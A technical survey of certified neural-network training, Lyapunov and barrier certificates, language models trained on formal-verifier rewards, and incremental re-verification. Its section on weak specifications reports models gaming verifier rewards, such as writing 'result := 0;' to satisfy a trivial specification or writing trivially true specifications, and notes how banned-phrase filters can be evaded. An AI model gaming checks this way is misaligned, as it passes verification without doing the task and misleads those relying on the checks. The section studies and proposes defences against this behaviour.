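For an image classifier, the property is usually local robustness, so each region surrounds one training image. The bound is a lower limit on the margin between the correct class's score and each other class's score across the region, and training computes the ordinary loss from these worst-case margins. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best methods currently rely on interval bounds, although these are looser than linear ones.

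The original method, from 2019, minimises

κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(loss computed from the bounds).

To keep training stable, κ falls from 1 to 0 while the region grows to its full size over hundreds of passes through the data. Newer methods also use the worst input a falsifier can find. MTL-IBP mixes the loss at that input with the loss from the bounds. SABR computes bounds only over a smaller box around that input, which makes them tighter but leaves the rest of the region uncovered. A low loss in either method is therefore not a proof, so a separate verifier has to check the trained network.

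*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives figures for the AD-CERT method. "Proved accuracy" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

| Data set | Permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
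| CIFAR-10 photographs | Smaller | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Larger | 53.69% | 35.84% |

Bound-based training lowers accuracy on unaltered images only slightly for digits. For photographs, training for robustness to larger changes lowered that accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Conventional training has long produced classifiers with over 95% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, but often with larger networks, so bound-based training may not account for the whole difference in accuracy between the two methods.

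Engineers can partly choose how much accuracy to give up. At the smaller setting, a rival method, CC-DIST, reached 81.55% ordinary and 64.60% proved accuracy, so it is better than AD-CERT on one measure and worse on the other. Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single results is misleading. They automatically searched each method's training settings and compared the full range of trade-offs it could reach. Most methods did better than their published results, which suggests that the original settings were poorly tuned. Recent progress was also smaller than claimed, especially for large permitted changes. SABR tended to do best when ordinary accuracy had priority, and MTL-IBP when proved accuracy did. An engineer who knows the lowest acceptable accuracy can look for the strongest guarantees without falling below it.

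### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as the position, speed and tilt of a drone, and chooses an action. Engineers often use the counterexample-guided loop for learned controllers, because the state may consist of only a few numbers and a verifier can then cover every combination of them. But a requirement such as "the drone never hits the ground" concerns a whole motion, not a single output. An auxiliary function of the state, which is a neural network in the work described here, turns such a requirement into conditions that a verifier can check state by state.

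A Lyapunov function V resembles an energy that the machine keeps losing until it comes to rest at a target state. It has to meet these conditions:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive at every other state in the region.
- V falls with every step of the motion, except at the target.

If motions also stay inside the region, they all end at the target. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the machine reaches the target.

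Suppose the state is a single number x, the next state is 1.5x + u, and a motor can supply any u between −1 and 1. Without the motor, x would grow by half at every step. The controller sets u = −x where the motor is strong enough and otherwise uses full power. Take V(x) = |x|. From x = 1.6 the next state is 1.4, so V falls. From x = 3 the next state is 3.5, so V rises. At x = 2 or −2, full power holds the state in place, so the region of attraction consists of all states strictly between −2 and 2.

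A verifier usually needs a box as its input set, whereas the region in which V stays below some value ρ can have any shape. Li and colleagues solve this by checking a combined condition over the whole box. At each state, either V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ and the next state x′ stays in the box, or V(x) is at least ρ and the state lies outside the claimed region. With the rules for "and" and "or" given earlier, the satisfaction function is

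f(x) = max( min( (1 − κ)V(x) − V(x′), d(x′) ), V(x) − ρ ),

where d(x′) is the distance from x′ to the nearest side of the box, counted as negative outside it.

A barrier certificate B works like a fence between the starting states and the unsafe ones:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the motion makes it fall.

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a system can never get from its starting states to a dangerous one. Suppose an object's excess temperature x starts at 1 or less, falls at a rate equal to x, and is dangerous at 3 or more. Then B = x − 2 is a barrier certificate. B is at most −1 at the start and at least 1 in the danger zone, and at x = 2, where B is zero, the temperature is falling at a rate of 2, so it can't rise past that point. Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier certificate doesn't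 guarantee that the system ever reaches a target.

### How a failure returns to training

A counterexample is now a state at which one of the conditions fails. If V rises there, training adds a penalty equal to the rate of increase. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the controller, the auxiliary network or both, but the engineer can't tell from the failure alone which is at fault. At x = 3 in the motor example, neither change would help because the motor is too weak, so the engineer has to claim a smaller region.

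Bound-based training uses boxes of states instead of individual states. Li and colleagues divide the state space into boxes, compute a lower bound on f over each one, and penalise every bound below zero. If training cannot raise a box's bound above zero, the method splits the box in two and returns both halves to the training set. Li and colleagues also recommend keeping a penalty on individual counterexamples.

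Splitting avoids some of the needless changes seen in the tiny network. With w still at 4, we can split the inputs at x = 0.5. In the left half, h₂ is zero, so y is at least 1. In the right half, h₁ is at least 2 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is at least 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. Together, these bounds prove the property for the original weights, and the output at x = 1 stays correct.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) describes a method that splits difficult boxes after every pass through the training set. Later training can bring back counterexamples in a box that had already passed. After training converged, the bounds still failed on up to 6% of the boxes, and the final verifier had to split them further. Even so, Li and colleagues report that, for a drone moving in a vertical plane, verifying a model trained on bounds was five times as fast as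 verifying one trained on counterexamples alone.

### Giving the loop a good starting point

Training on counterexamples is most effective when the controller already nearly works. If the controller starts out poor, new counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* therefore describes a method that postpones training on counterexamples to a second stage.

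The first stage trains the controller and a Lyapunov function, V, whose values lie between 0 and 1. V should be below 1 in the region of attraction, the set of states from which the machine recovers, and close to 1 elsewhere. Each training batch mixes states from both sides of the region's current boundary, because the region can be tiny compared with the space around it. For a cart balancing a pole, it filled less than 1% of the final training box, so random samples would nearly all have missed it. The method also simulates motions from inside the current region and enlarges the box to include the furthest states that successful motions visit. In the second stage, a falsifier searches for states at which V rises, and training corrects these violations while a further penalty keeps the shape of V roughly unchanged.

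The researchers left out parts of the method to see which ones mattered. For the cart and pole, the share of training runs that passed each test was:

| Training | Simulated motions all reach the target | Falsifier finds no counterexample | Verifier proves the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both stages, with random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
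| Loop only, with growing box | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third row shows that passing a simulated test does not establish that the Lyapunov conditions hold. Every controller from the first stage passed the test, but a falsifier found states that violated the conditions for each one. The controllers may still have been stable, since the fault may have been in the Lyapunov function.

The method also proved stability from many more starting states than earlier methods had. On six problems with two state variables, the proved regions were 2.3 to 6 times as large as the best earlier result. For the cart and pole, the region was 330 times as large, though the earlier method had succeeded in only one of five runs. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier methods modelled time in discrete steps and this one models it as continuous.

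Verification became the obstacle as the number of state variables grew. The proof for the cart and pole, which have four, took about 21 hours. For a planar drone with six, the verifier needed 58 hours to prove only that motions starting in a certain region stay there. The claims about the drone's full region of attraction rest on a falsifier's search that found no counterexamples. For a drone with twelve variables, even that test failed, and the evidence is a million simulated motions that all reached the target.

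### One training run or many rounds

Training needs no separate verification if the loss covers every condition over every region. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, built such a loss from three terms, one for each condition on B. Their method passes whole sets of states through the network as zonotopes, which are boxes that can slant to represent how values depend on each other. When the loss reaches zero, B is a valid barrier certificate.

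The third condition is the hardest to include because it applies only where B is zero, and that boundary moves whenever the weights change. At each training step, the method splits the state space into pieces, discards those that provably contain no part of the boundary, and bounds the direction of motion on the rest.

The researchers compared their method with FOSSIL, a tool that uses the counterexample-guided loop. They used 13 problems with ten random starts each. Six of them show the range of results:

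| Problem | State variables | Time, set-based | Time, FOSSIL | FOSSIL's rounds | FOSSIL's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo (4D) | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 4.9 | 100% |
| Peruffo (6D) | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s | 11.2 | 70% |
| Peruffo (8D) | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 17.4 | 80% |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s | 8.3 | 90% |
| Ratschan (9D) | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 1.0 | 100% |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 1.1 | 100% |

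FOSSIL was faster than set-based training on four of the 13 problems in Kranzlmüller and colleagues' results, although they call it "consistently slower". It needed only one or two rounds on each of those four. Set-based training had its largest advantage on the Peruffo problems, where FOSSIL needed many rounds. The counterexample loop is therefore a reasonable first choice when a few counterexamples are likely to be enough.

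Set-based training succeeded from every random start on all 13 problems, but the network and splitting settings were chosen separately for each problem. In a separate test of 12 combinations of network and settings on the Exponential problem, none succeeded in more than 90% of runs, and eight never succeeded. In all these experiments, training changes only B, while the equations of motion stay fixed. Training can therefore fail even when the system is safe, because the network may be too simple to separate the safe states from the unsafe ones.

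### Finding every failing piece at once

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample, which provides little data for training. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use a verifier that returns a counterexample from every part of the state space where the Lyapunov conditions fail. It relies on a ReLU network being linear within each piece of its input space. Hyperlyve lists all the pieces by moving from each to its neighbours across their shared sides. This can be practical even for networks whose neurons have a huge number of possible on-off patterns. For an ACAS Xu network, it found only 39,835 pieces in the region examined and listed them in eight seconds.

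Within each piece, V has a constant slope and is lowest at a corner. The verifier can therefore determine whether V is positive by checking the corners, and whether V falls by bounding only the equations of motion. When Hyperlyve gets a counterexample where V doesn't fall, it moves that point to the worst violation nearby, adds it to all the earlier counterexamples and trains V again.

The researchers tested the verifier on candidates from early and late in the loop for two systems, the three-variable Lorenz equations and a four-variable robot arm with two joints and a neural controller.

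| Candidate for V | First counterexample, α,β-CROWN | First counterexample, Vibecheck | First counterexample, Hyperlyve | All counterexamples, Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, early | 2.0 s | 2.3 s | 2.4 s | 221 in 11.8 s |
| Lorenz, late | 47.3 s | 8.8 s | 2.7 s | 1 in 11.8 s |
| Robot arm, early | 2.6 s | 2.3 s | 2.4 s | 545 in 136 s |
| Robot arm, late | 3,160 s | Over 1 hour | 13.2 s | 1 in 125 s |

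Early candidates fail in so many places that any tool finds a counterexample quickly. Late in the loop, there may be only one failing piece left, and a general verifier can spend most of an hour searching for it. Hyperlyve also proved the finished Lyapunov function for the arm in 143 seconds, while the other two verifiers ran out of time.

The complete loop took 53 minutes on average for the arm, counting only successful runs, and 77 seconds for an epidemic model with ten variables. FOSSIL was faster on the epidemic models with three and four variables but timed out on those with eight or more. Hyperlyve trains only V, not the controller. If the controller is unstable, no valid V exists, and the loop runs until someone stops it.

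Yarbrough and colleagues say that Hyperlyve proves stability throughout the chosen box, but their tests do not check that motions stay inside it. In one of their examples, both variables range from −10 to 10, and the first changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂. At the corner where both equal 10, this rate is 90, so a motion starting there leaves the box at once. Earlier work had shown that this system returns to the target, but the three conditions alone don't prove it. They cover only starting states from which a motion can't leave the box unless V rises. Li and colleagues' condition on the next state closes this gap.

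### What the proof leaves out

All these proofs concern equations that a real machine never follows exactly. Suppose the state in the motor example actually grows by 60% per step instead of 50%. From x = 1.8, the equations used in the proof give a next state of 1.7. The real machine moves to 1.88, then to about 2.01, and never comes back. Retraining cannot reveal the mistake, because the verifier generates its counterexamples from the same wrong equations.

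Engineers can allow for such errors by proving the property for a range of equations. In the example, if the growth is anywhere between 40% and 60%, the controller is stable for all states between −1.67 and 1.67. This region is smaller, but it holds for every machine in the range. Li and colleagues give a general version for disturbances such as gusts of wind, which they treat as additional inputs. Suppose V falls by a fraction κ at every step before the disturbance adds at most v. If V starts no higher than ρ, it will stay no higher than ρ as long as v ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, for example, the disturbance may add up to 0.1 per step. Because of the disturbance, the machine may never settle exactly at the target. The verifier also has more inputs to split, and someone has to measure how large the errors and disturbances can become.

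The proofs also usually assume that the controller knows the true state. That assumption failed for TaxiNet because its camera network often estimated the aircraft's position incorrectly.

Most of the Lyapunov proofs also omit a small area around the target, where V and its rate of change are so close to zero that rounding errors matter. Hyperlyve leaves out states within 0.000001 of the target, and FOSSIL leaves out those within about 0.0001. The two-stage method proves that motions enter a small region around the target and stay there, which is enough for many machines.

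## Language models trained on verifier results

A successful counterexample-guided loop proves a property of the network itself, but when a language model's plan, program or mathematical proof passes a verifier, the guarantee covers only that output. Developers train the model on verifier results so that more outputs pass, but this doesn't verify the model. Even if the pass rate is high, the next output may fail, so anyone who needs a guarantee has to run the verifier on every output.

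### Driving instructions and traffic rules

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, trained Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, to write driving instructions that obey traffic rules. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt such as "Steps for turning right at a traffic light".
2. A second prompt makes it rephrase each answer in a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
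3. A program turns the rephrased steps into a finite automaton, with one state for each step and conditions for moving between states.
4. A model checker combines this automaton with a world model, a second automaton that describes how lights, cars and pedestrians can change. It then tests every possible sequence of events against 15 rules.
5. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred answer.
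6. Training makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model gives two answers for a right turn at a stop sign. (The answers are invented, but the rules are from the paper.)

| Rule | A: "Stop. If there is no car from the left and no pedestrian on the right, turn right." | B: "If there is no car from the left, turn right." |
|---|---|---|
| At a stop sign, stop at some point | Satisfied | Broken when no car comes |
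| Never turn right with a car from the left or a pedestrian on the right | Satisfied | Broken when there is a pedestrian |
| Never turn right at a stop sign with a car from the left | Satisfied | Satisfied |

A satisfies three rules and B one, so A is preferred. The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Suppose the original writes A with probability 2% and B with probability 4%, and training changes these to 4% and 2%. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities.) A is now twice as likely and B half as likely, so the margin is ln 2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 1.39. The loss falls as this margin grows.

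The pair would be the same if B had satisfied two rules. All rules also count equally, so an answer that endangers pedestrians can rank above one that breaks two rules about moving off promptly.

Training on about 3,000 pairs raised the share of rules satisfied from 60% to over 90%, and the share also rose on tasks that were not in the training data. In one case, the untrained model's instructions for a right turn told the vehicle to check for cars from the left and then for pedestrians. The model checker found that the light could turn red and a car could arrive during the second check, and the vehicle would then turn without looking again. The trained model's instructions checked for both at once and satisfied all 15 rules. The training used only the number of rules satisfied, not the sequence of events that the model checker found.

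Nobody has proved that the automaton matches the instructions. For the right turn before training, the code in the paper's appendix checks for cars from the right, but the instructions in the main text are to check the left. The code may belong to a different answer, but no step of the method would catch a mismatch like this.

The world model is also unproved, and Yang and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if it includes everything that can happen. Before training, the language model's instructions for a left turn were to wait for a green left-turn light and then for oncoming traffic to clear. After training, they were to turn as soon as the light was green. The new instructions satisfy all 15 rules, whereas the more cautious originals broke one. Presumably the world model contains no cars that run a red light.

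Yang and colleagues argue that the guarantees also hold on real roads because an object detector was about as accurate on photographs as on simulator images. But a detector could be equally accurate in both settings and still miss one pedestrian in 20, in which case the controller would act on false information.

### Rewards from program verifiers

A program verifier reads the program itself, so no language model has to translate it. Verifiers such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python) need a specification, an implementation and proof annotations. The specification states what the program may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its result. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof annotations are intermediate facts that help the verifier prove that the code meets the specification.

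The hardest annotations to find are usually loop invariants, facts that stay true every time a loop repeats. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts with x = 0 and y = 100, then repeatedly adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y is zero or less. The specification requires x to be greater than y at the end. A suitable invariant is 5x + 3y = 300, which stays true because each repetition adds 15 to the sum and subtracts 15 from it. When the loop stops, y is at most 0, so 5x is at least 300 and x is at least 60.

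The verifier breaks the problem into small logical claims, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. Developers can turn the outcome into a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones.

The early successes were in mathematics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover and AlphaProof both learned this way from Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A later system, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level problems. Verified software is harder to train on, partly because far fewer verified programs than formal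 proofs are available.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from ProRepair's, trained models to write programs together with their proofs. The model has up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, read its error messages and revise the program. Training compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

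If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, four failed attempts all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. Ma and colleagues instead reward each attempt for the share of proof obligations it meets. Rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the model can learn from the best attempt even though all four failed.

The share is a weighted average over types of obligation. When the task is to write a program, guarantees about the result have a weight of 1 and safety checks, such as staying within the bounds of a list, have a weight of 0.5. If a problem has two guarantees and four safety checks, an attempt that proves one guarantee and three checks scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 1.5 ≈ 0.58. The obligations are counted before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by adding trivial ones.

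An additional check compares the specification with the original and looks for commands that tell the verifier to accept a claim without proof. Together, the parts of the reward produce this ranking:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof of the original specification | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
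| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

Ma and colleagues compared training methods on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights. The figures are the share of test problems solved:

| Training | Write program and proof | Write proof only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
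| Reward for pass or fail | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Reward for share of obligations | 93.5% | 76.7% |

Partial credit helped greatly when the model had to write everything, but hardly at all when it had to write only the proof. Imitating finished proofs made the model worse. Ma and colleagues explain that a finished proof doesn't show which correction to try when the current attempt is failing.

For the programming task, a second model trained only on proofs also rewrote the annotations of each submission, and the better of the original and rewritten submissions counted. Without this help, the main model solved 88.7% of the problems. The researchers picked the version of each model that did best on the test problems, so the results after training are probably somewhat too high.

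On SWE-Proof, whose problems come from real Python projects, the success rate for writing programs rose from 56.3% to 100%, and for proofs alone from 3.1% to 68.8%. These percentages all match whole numbers out of 32, which suggests the test sample was small. The DafnyBench model also improved on a set of Verus problems, which use a language and verifier it had not trained on. Its success rate for writing programs there rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

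Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, two general-purpose models from Anthropic, solved 92.7% and 97.6% of the DafnyBench programming problems without this training. The training is therefore mainly useful for bringing a smaller, open model up to their level.

### Counterexamples written by the model

An error message may report only that an invariant fails before the loop starts. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, trained a model to work out a concrete counterexample before it corrects a proof. In program proofs, a counterexample is a state of the running program in which a claim in the proof is false, though the program itself may be correct.

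One of their example programs finds the largest profit from buying on one day and selling on a later one. It goes through the prices in order and keeps the best profit so far. The faulty proof includes the claim that this number is already at least as large as every possible profit in the whole list. With the prices 5, 3 and 7, the best profit before the first step is 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 earns 2. This counterexample points to the correction, which is to limit the claim to the days already processed.

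The researchers started from QwQ-32B, an open model, and trained it in two stages. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received failed proofs together with correct ones and wrote a counterexample and an explanation for each. QwQ-32B then learned to imitate these 461 examples. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model wrote a counterexample, an explanation and a corrected proof, and received a reward if Verus accepted the proof. A separate tool set the reward to zero if the model had changed the program or its specification.

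Another reward encourages the model to state invariants in a useful order. In a binary search, for example, a claim about the values to the left of a position helps only after another invariant has established that the position lies within the list. The reward is the share of the reference proof's invariants that the model finds, multiplied by the share of dependencies it puts in the right order. A model that finds four of five invariants and orders three of four dependencies correctly receives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

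Sun and colleagues tested each version on 471 Verus problems, with up to ten rounds of correction:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, trained to explain failures in prose | 39.3% |
| QwQ-32B, trained to write counterexamples | 50.5% |
| The same, plus reward for pass or fail | 53.7% |
| The same, plus reward for order | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extra training | 55.9% |

Switching from prose to counterexamples helped more than adding a pass-or-fail reward. The trained model leads Sonnet 4.5 by 5.7 percentage points, but 266 of the problems come from a single set of programs with obscured variable names. If all seven sets count equally, the lead shrinks to 2.4 points. On 53 tasks from real systems software, the trained model solved 30.2%, compared with Sonnet's 75.5%.

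Nobody checks whether the model's counterexamples are true, and they are rewarded only through the proofs that follow them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some describe impossible executions. To test whether the counterexamples are useful anyway, the researchers gave them to three other models along with 118 difficult failed proofs. Compared with diagnoses in prose, the counterexamples raised the number of successful corrections from 14 to 23 for DeepSeek-V4, from 37 to 46 for Sonnet 4.5 and from 16 to 18 for Qwen3-Coder.

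Some of these "counterexamples" contain no violation. In one, a program cubes the numbers 10, 20 and 30 without error, but Verus reports a possible overflow because the loop's invariants don't repeat the limits on the inputs. The remedy is to add those limits to the proof without changing the program.

### Curating invariants for small models

Pinto and colleagues use the verifier to select training data, not to calculate a reward. A verifier that proves a program correct also produces the invariants it used, but these are often far too complicated to be useful training examples. For the program with x and y above, the verifier UAutomizer produced a 603-character formula that lists 21 separate cases.

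The researchers' tool, Wonda, first removes redundant parts from each long invariant. A language model then generates up to four simpler versions, and UAutomizer tests whether each one is an invariant and whether it is strong enough to prove the final property. In the example, x ≥ 0 is an invariant but too weak, while 5x + 3y = 300 passes both tests and has 18 characters in code. This process produced 7,284 examples.

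The researchers trained several small models on the data at each stage and tested them on 123 difficult problems. The table gives the share of problems for which the model produced a correct invariant:

| Model | No training | Raw invariants | Redundancy removed | Simplified and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.5% | 18.7% | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8% | 29.3% | 33.1% | 44.4% |
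| Mistral-7B | 18.4% | 17.1% | 24.9% | 31.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 31.2% | 36.3% | 45.5% |

Training on raw invariants made two of the four models worse, even though UAutomizer had proved every invariant. Proof that an example is correct therefore does not guarantee that a model can learn from it. On easier problems, training on raw invariants also lowered Qwen3-4B's result from 42.3% to 26.9%.

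Pinto and colleagues also report that a trained model with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a much more capable model from OpenAI, on the average time needed to verify a program. The average was about 163 seconds with either model and 193 seconds with neither. GPT-5.2 produced correct invariants for 72.4% of the problems, compared with 43.4% for the trained model. A wrong invariant adds no time in this calculation, because the ordinary verifier runs alongside and the faster result counts.

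### Choosing the feedback

| Feedback | How training uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | As a reward | Nothing to learn when every attempt fails |
| Number of rules or obligations met | As a reward or to rank answers | An output can score well without doing its job |
| Error message | As text the model reads before its next attempt | Often gives the place of the failure but not the reason |
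| Counterexample | As text the model writes or reads before a correction | May be false if a model wrote it |

None of these studies compares all four kinds of feedback. A developer can combine them. Ma and colleagues, for example, let the model read error messages and rewarded it for the share of obligations it met. Pass or fail is enough when the model already solves most problems in some of its attempts. Counting the obligations met is most useful when complete successes are rare. Counterexamples are worth trying when the model keeps misreading error messages, but they take more preparation because someone has to produce the examples for the first stage of training.

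### Programs that satisfy a weak specification

Tan trained a model with about 7 billion weights to write Dafny programs for problems adapted from programming contests. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for one that Dafny could build but not verify, and 0 otherwise. On 265 test problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Given the partial rewards, an average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the programs passed verification.

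Tan then looked at what the model had written. One problem, "Cowbell Packing", asked for the result of a calculation, but the specification required only that the result not be negative:

`ensures result >= 0`

The model's entire program was:

`result := 0;`

The proof is valid, but the program doesn't solve the problem. The model had not altered the specification or disabled the verifier, so Tan's checks for cheating found nothing.

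In another problem, the specification contained a function that calculated the required area of a farm, and the model called it. That program gives the right answer and might satisfy a user, but it is poor training data because the model gets the full reward without learning to work out the solution.

Tan examined only five problems in detail and gives no overall frequency for these shortcuts. In response to the shortcuts, Tan asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate a larger collection of problems on difficulty, how well each specification matched its task, and how much of the solution it revealed. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 problems. Because it also removed easy problems, the number discarded does not measure how many specifications were weak.

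The filtered problems were much harder. In a new run, the average reward on test problems reached 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Tan had more success with a larger model that was allowed up to four attempts and could read Dafny's error messages between them. A success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. The share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This result is more credible than the original 0.581, although it still depends on a language model to judge which specifications are good.

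The traffic rules of Yang and colleagues have a similar weakness. A car that never moves satisfies at least 12 of the 15 rules, or 80%, which is better than the untrained model's 60%. The other three require the car to move off eventually. In the trained model's published answers, the car does make its turns, so the model didn't learn this shortcut in those cases. A developer could rule out the shortcut by requiring every answer to complete its task before counting the other rules.

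Tests can catch some failures that a proof misses. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues' model had to fix a bug in a real Python project and also write a separate, formally verifiable program that described the correct behaviour. After training, 88.1% of the programs passed verification, but only 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's own tests, which the model had not seen. If both figures come from the same test run, at least 15.6% of the problems had a valid proof but a failed fix. These failures don't necessarily mean the specification was wrong, because the proof covers the separate program, not the fix.

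The incentive to game the verifier is stronger when the model also writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for specifications consistent with its code learned to write weak ones that were trivially true. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that, during training, an empty specification that passes can receive a higher reward than a meaningful one that fails. It gives no reward for specifications such as `ensures true`, which guarantees nothing, or `requires false`, which permits no inputs and so makes any guarantee provable. However, a model can easily evade a list of forbidden phrases, for example by writing `result == result`, which is as empty as `true`.

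*SpecRL* therefore also uses tests to estimate how complete a specification is. A complete specification allows the right result and rules out wrong ones. If the correct answer to a test case is 7, a specification that also accepts 0 is too weak. The tests catch many evasions, but only for the inputs they include.

*Re:Form* describes a stricter method, in which Dafny checks by logical implication whether one specification is stronger than another. A specification is at least as strong as a reference if it accepts every input the reference accepts and its guarantees imply the reference's. The comparison covers every input, but it is only as reliable as the reference. One program that Sun and colleagues print, `count_less_than`, takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and its specification requires the result to equal the length of the list. Judging by its name, the program should return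 1 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 2, but the specification requires 3.

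## Re-verifying a retrained model

A proof about a neural network depends on the network's weights, so it no longer applies after retraining. The counterexample-guided loop therefore requires a new proof in every round, and a single proof can take hours. Incremental verification tries to save time by starting from the proof for the old weights. Retraining a language model does not invalidate proofs about programs it has already written, because those proofs concern only the programs.

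### Why a proof does not carry over

Consider again the tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(2x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = h₁ − w·h₂.

The property requires y to be at least zero. With w = 5.98, the lowest output is 0.01, at x = 1, so the property holds. If retraining raises w to 6.02, a change of less than 1%, the output at x = 1 falls to −0.01. The property then fails only in the last 0.25% of the range of x, so test accuracy can easily stay the same.

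An old proof can also become invalid although the property still holds. Kern and Teuber, in *Proof Certificates for Neural Network Retraining*, illustrate how a solver proves that a case contains no counterexample. It writes the case and the violation as equations and shows that they contradict each other. In their example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ must not be negative, and

2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₃ = 5
−x₁ − 2x₂ + 5x₃ = −6.

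Adding the two equations gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = −1, which is impossible. The multipliers 1 and 1 are a certificate that anyone can check without trusting the solver.

Now suppose retraining changes the −6 to −4. The sum becomes 1, and the contradiction disappears. But twice the first equation plus three times the second gives x₁ + 7x₃ = −2, so there is still no counterexample, and the proof only needs new multipliers. If retraining changes the number to −3 instead, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 solve both equations. This is a counterexample, so no multipliers can rule it out. The old certificate fails in both cases, so its failure doesn't show whether a counterexample exists.

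### The tree of cases

A finished branch-and-bound proof is a tree whose root is the whole input set. The verifier split a case in two whenever its lower bound on the satisfaction function was negative. The leaves are the cases it did not have to split, so each has a bound of at least zero. Because the leaves together cover the whole input set, their bounds amount to a proof.

Suppose w is 4.9 in the tiny network before retraining and 5.1 afterwards. Interval bounds give the following tree:

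| Range of x | Bound before | Bound after | Role in the new proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1.45 | – | Already split, so no new bound needed |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Leaf kept, because h₂ is zero here and w has no effect |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.45 | – | Already split, so no new bound needed |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.725 | Leaf rechecked, and it passes |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Leaf rechecked, and it has to split |
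| 0.75 to 0.875 | – | 0.588 | New leaf |
| 0.875 to 1 | – | 0.2 | New leaf |

The verifier computes four new bounds when it starts from the old leaves, instead of the seven it would compute from scratch. Retraining usually changes weights in every layer, so the verifier has to recheck nearly every leaf.

Splitting the inputs becomes impractical with thousands of pixels, so verifiers for image networks usually split instead on whether a ReLU unit is on or off.

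### Reusing the tree and its best splits

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses such trees. It starts from the old leaves and uses the old proof to identify which splits were worth making.

Reusing the leaves saves only the bounds at the nodes above them, which make up just under half of any such tree. Larger savings require a smaller tree. IVAN therefore rates each split by how much it raised the bound in the half where it helped less. If a case had a bound of −7 and its halves had bounds of −3 and −6.9, the rating is only 0.1, because the second half remained almost as hard as the original case. IVAN averages these ratings for each ReLU unit. When it needs a further split, it scores the candidates by

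α·(verifier's usual estimate) + (1 − α)·(average rating − θ),

where α sets how much the usual estimate counts and θ is the rating below which a split counts as poor.

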